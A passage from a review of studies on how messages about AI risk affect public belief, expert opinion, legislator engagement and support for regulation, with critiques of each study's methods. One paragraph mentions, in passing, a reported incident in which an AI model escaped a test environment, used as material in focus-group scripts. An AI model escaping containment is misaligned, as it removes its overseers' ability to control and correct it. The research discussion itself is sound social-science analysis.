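The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

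Reading about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction rated AI as slightly *more* capable of causing these harms too. The best evidence that extinction headlines distract from present harms came from the second experiment, in which people who read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower out of ten. That result narrowly missed significance after the correction, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. People thought present harms were more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they read.

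An ordinary reader can apparently worry about both extinction and the present harms of AI. Institutions may be different, because they have limited money and time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, notes that the finding doesn't show how such stories affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A legislator who worries equally about extinction and biased hiring software may still have time to hold a hearing on only one of them.

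### Messages for campaigns

Campaigners want to know which message will get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk, with three on each theme. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

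Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children, and existential risk ranked last. It was last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the ranking doesn't test them.

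A forced choice always leaves something in last place, even if every message on the list is persuasive. Someone might find a warning about extinction alarming and still pick the one about their job. The ranking is therefore compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines change what people believe. A single message can also distort the score of a whole theme. Mental health scored poorly mainly because people disliked one message about an AI therapist, and without that message its score would have been about average.

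It is also unclear whether the winning messages would get anyone to act. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected them to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, held in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people listening to a script turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. The first script argued that catastrophe was worth worrying about because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

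Between the rounds, full details emerged of an incident in which an AI model escaped from a test environment. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story in the second script. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and the idea of a future catastrophe stopped sounding like scaremongering to them. People may reasonably give more weight to an actual event than to a prediction from someone who sells AI.

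The incident may not explain the whole difference in results, because the second script differed in other ways. It included an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it described AI as dehumanising instead of claiming that AI makes people dumber. Participants in that round also began to bring up films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. Engagious thinks the script's mention of Hollywood may have prompted them, so a script that told a factual story about a real system may still have led people to fictional comparisons it didn't supply.

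Who pays for a message test matters, because a client can choose which results to publish. The Engagious memo doesn't name a client or funder, or give the number of participants. Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and their paper argues for mobilising the public to demand AI regulation. Their result supports the strategy they recommend, so it would be good for a team with no stake in it to repeat the test. Georgia State University paid for Palm and colleagues' survey.

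### Experts and legislators

AI experts may be harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them and randomly assigned each person one of four texts: an explanation of alignment by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. The experts rated nine statements before and after reading, and none of the texts changed their views significantly.

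This is weak evidence that experts can't be persuaded. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the survey could have missed anything but a very large effect.

Field found that the experts' beliefs formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, while others saw it as an uncontrollable agent, more like a species than a piece of software. Among experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Learning about the subject may change how people see AI, or people who already see it as an agent may be more inclined to read about controlling it.

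Legislators seem to respond about as much to stories as to expert information. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and a control email gave only the think tank's background.

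Emails with expert information got 28% more engagement than the control email, and emails with stories got 34% more. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about economic competition. Schiff and Schiff report that legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI were more likely to respond.

Engagement meant clicking a link, or signing up for or attending a webinar. A legislator might click on the story of Williams's arrest and then vote against regulating facial recognition. The experiment shows how to get a legislator's office to look at AI policy, but it didn't measure what anyone thought about that policy afterwards.

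### Does more worry mean more support for rules?

Several of these studies, and two others that measured people's views before and after a message, allow a rough comparison between what people believe about AI's risks and what they want done about them.

| Study | Message | Change in belief about risk | Change in support for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palm and colleagues | article about benefits | effects on daily life 0.40 better, out of 7 | no clear change in importance of federal regulation |
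| Palm and colleagues | article about risks | effects on daily life 0.80 worse, out of 7 | importance of federal regulation up 0.21, out of 7 |
| Existential Risk Observatory | news items about extinction | average estimate of extinction up 4 to 11 points | "yes" to a government-imposed pause up from 22% to 35% |
| Kestin and Soares | talk and discussion | average estimate of catastrophe up 6 points | agreement that the risk should be a global priority up from 93% to 96% |

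Palm and colleagues' results are the most reliable of these because participants were assigned articles at random. The article about risks changed expectations about daily life nearly four times as much as it changed views on regulation. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some of their participants about AI policy and a petition, but the main text of their paper focuses on beliefs about risk.

The talk in the last row took place at Harvard in March 2026. Soares gave the talk, based on his and Yudkowsky's book, and Kestin moderated the discussion. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 members of the audience. There was no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk arguing that AI might kill everyone, so the size of the change is weak evidence about the public. How the change varied with familiarity is more informative.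 People who had heard little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them.

The audience's views on priorities could hardly have moved much, since 93% already agreed. Support for regulating AI is high among the general public too. Even in March 2020, according to *Media Messages and U.S. Public Opinion about Artificial Intelligence*, a majority of Americans favoured regulating AI, though few wanted to ban it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters in which 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, so a message could win over at most the other 14%. The institute is an advocacy-linked pollster, but it asked about federal oversight in eight ways and found support between 59% and 78%.

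In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, which studies how to make the public aware of extinction risks, surveyed about 50 people for each news item it tested. An article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* raised average estimates of the chance of extinction the most. But support for a government pause on AI development was highest afterwards, at 52% and 44%, among people who had watched items on CNBC and CNN that argued specifically for one. So it may help to tell people what to do about a danger as well as how large it is. The samples were small, however, and without a control group, some of the change may come from people guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

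This might also help to explain why Pauketat and colleagues' autonomous office assistant made AI seem more harmful without clearly raising support for bans.

In the first round of focus groups, Engagious found that participants backed six specific measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The measures included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch". Many participants had more immediate worries, such as jobs, privacy and AI's effects on children, which are reason enough to want some rules. Conservatives preferred the specific measures to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy.

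Support for a policy also depends on what people can choose instead. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 63% of voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but only 21% preferred it to mandatory safety standards. Researchers who offered participants only a ban or no regulation could therefore find strong support for a ban among people who would rather have standards, and might wrongly attribute that support to the metaphor the participants had read.
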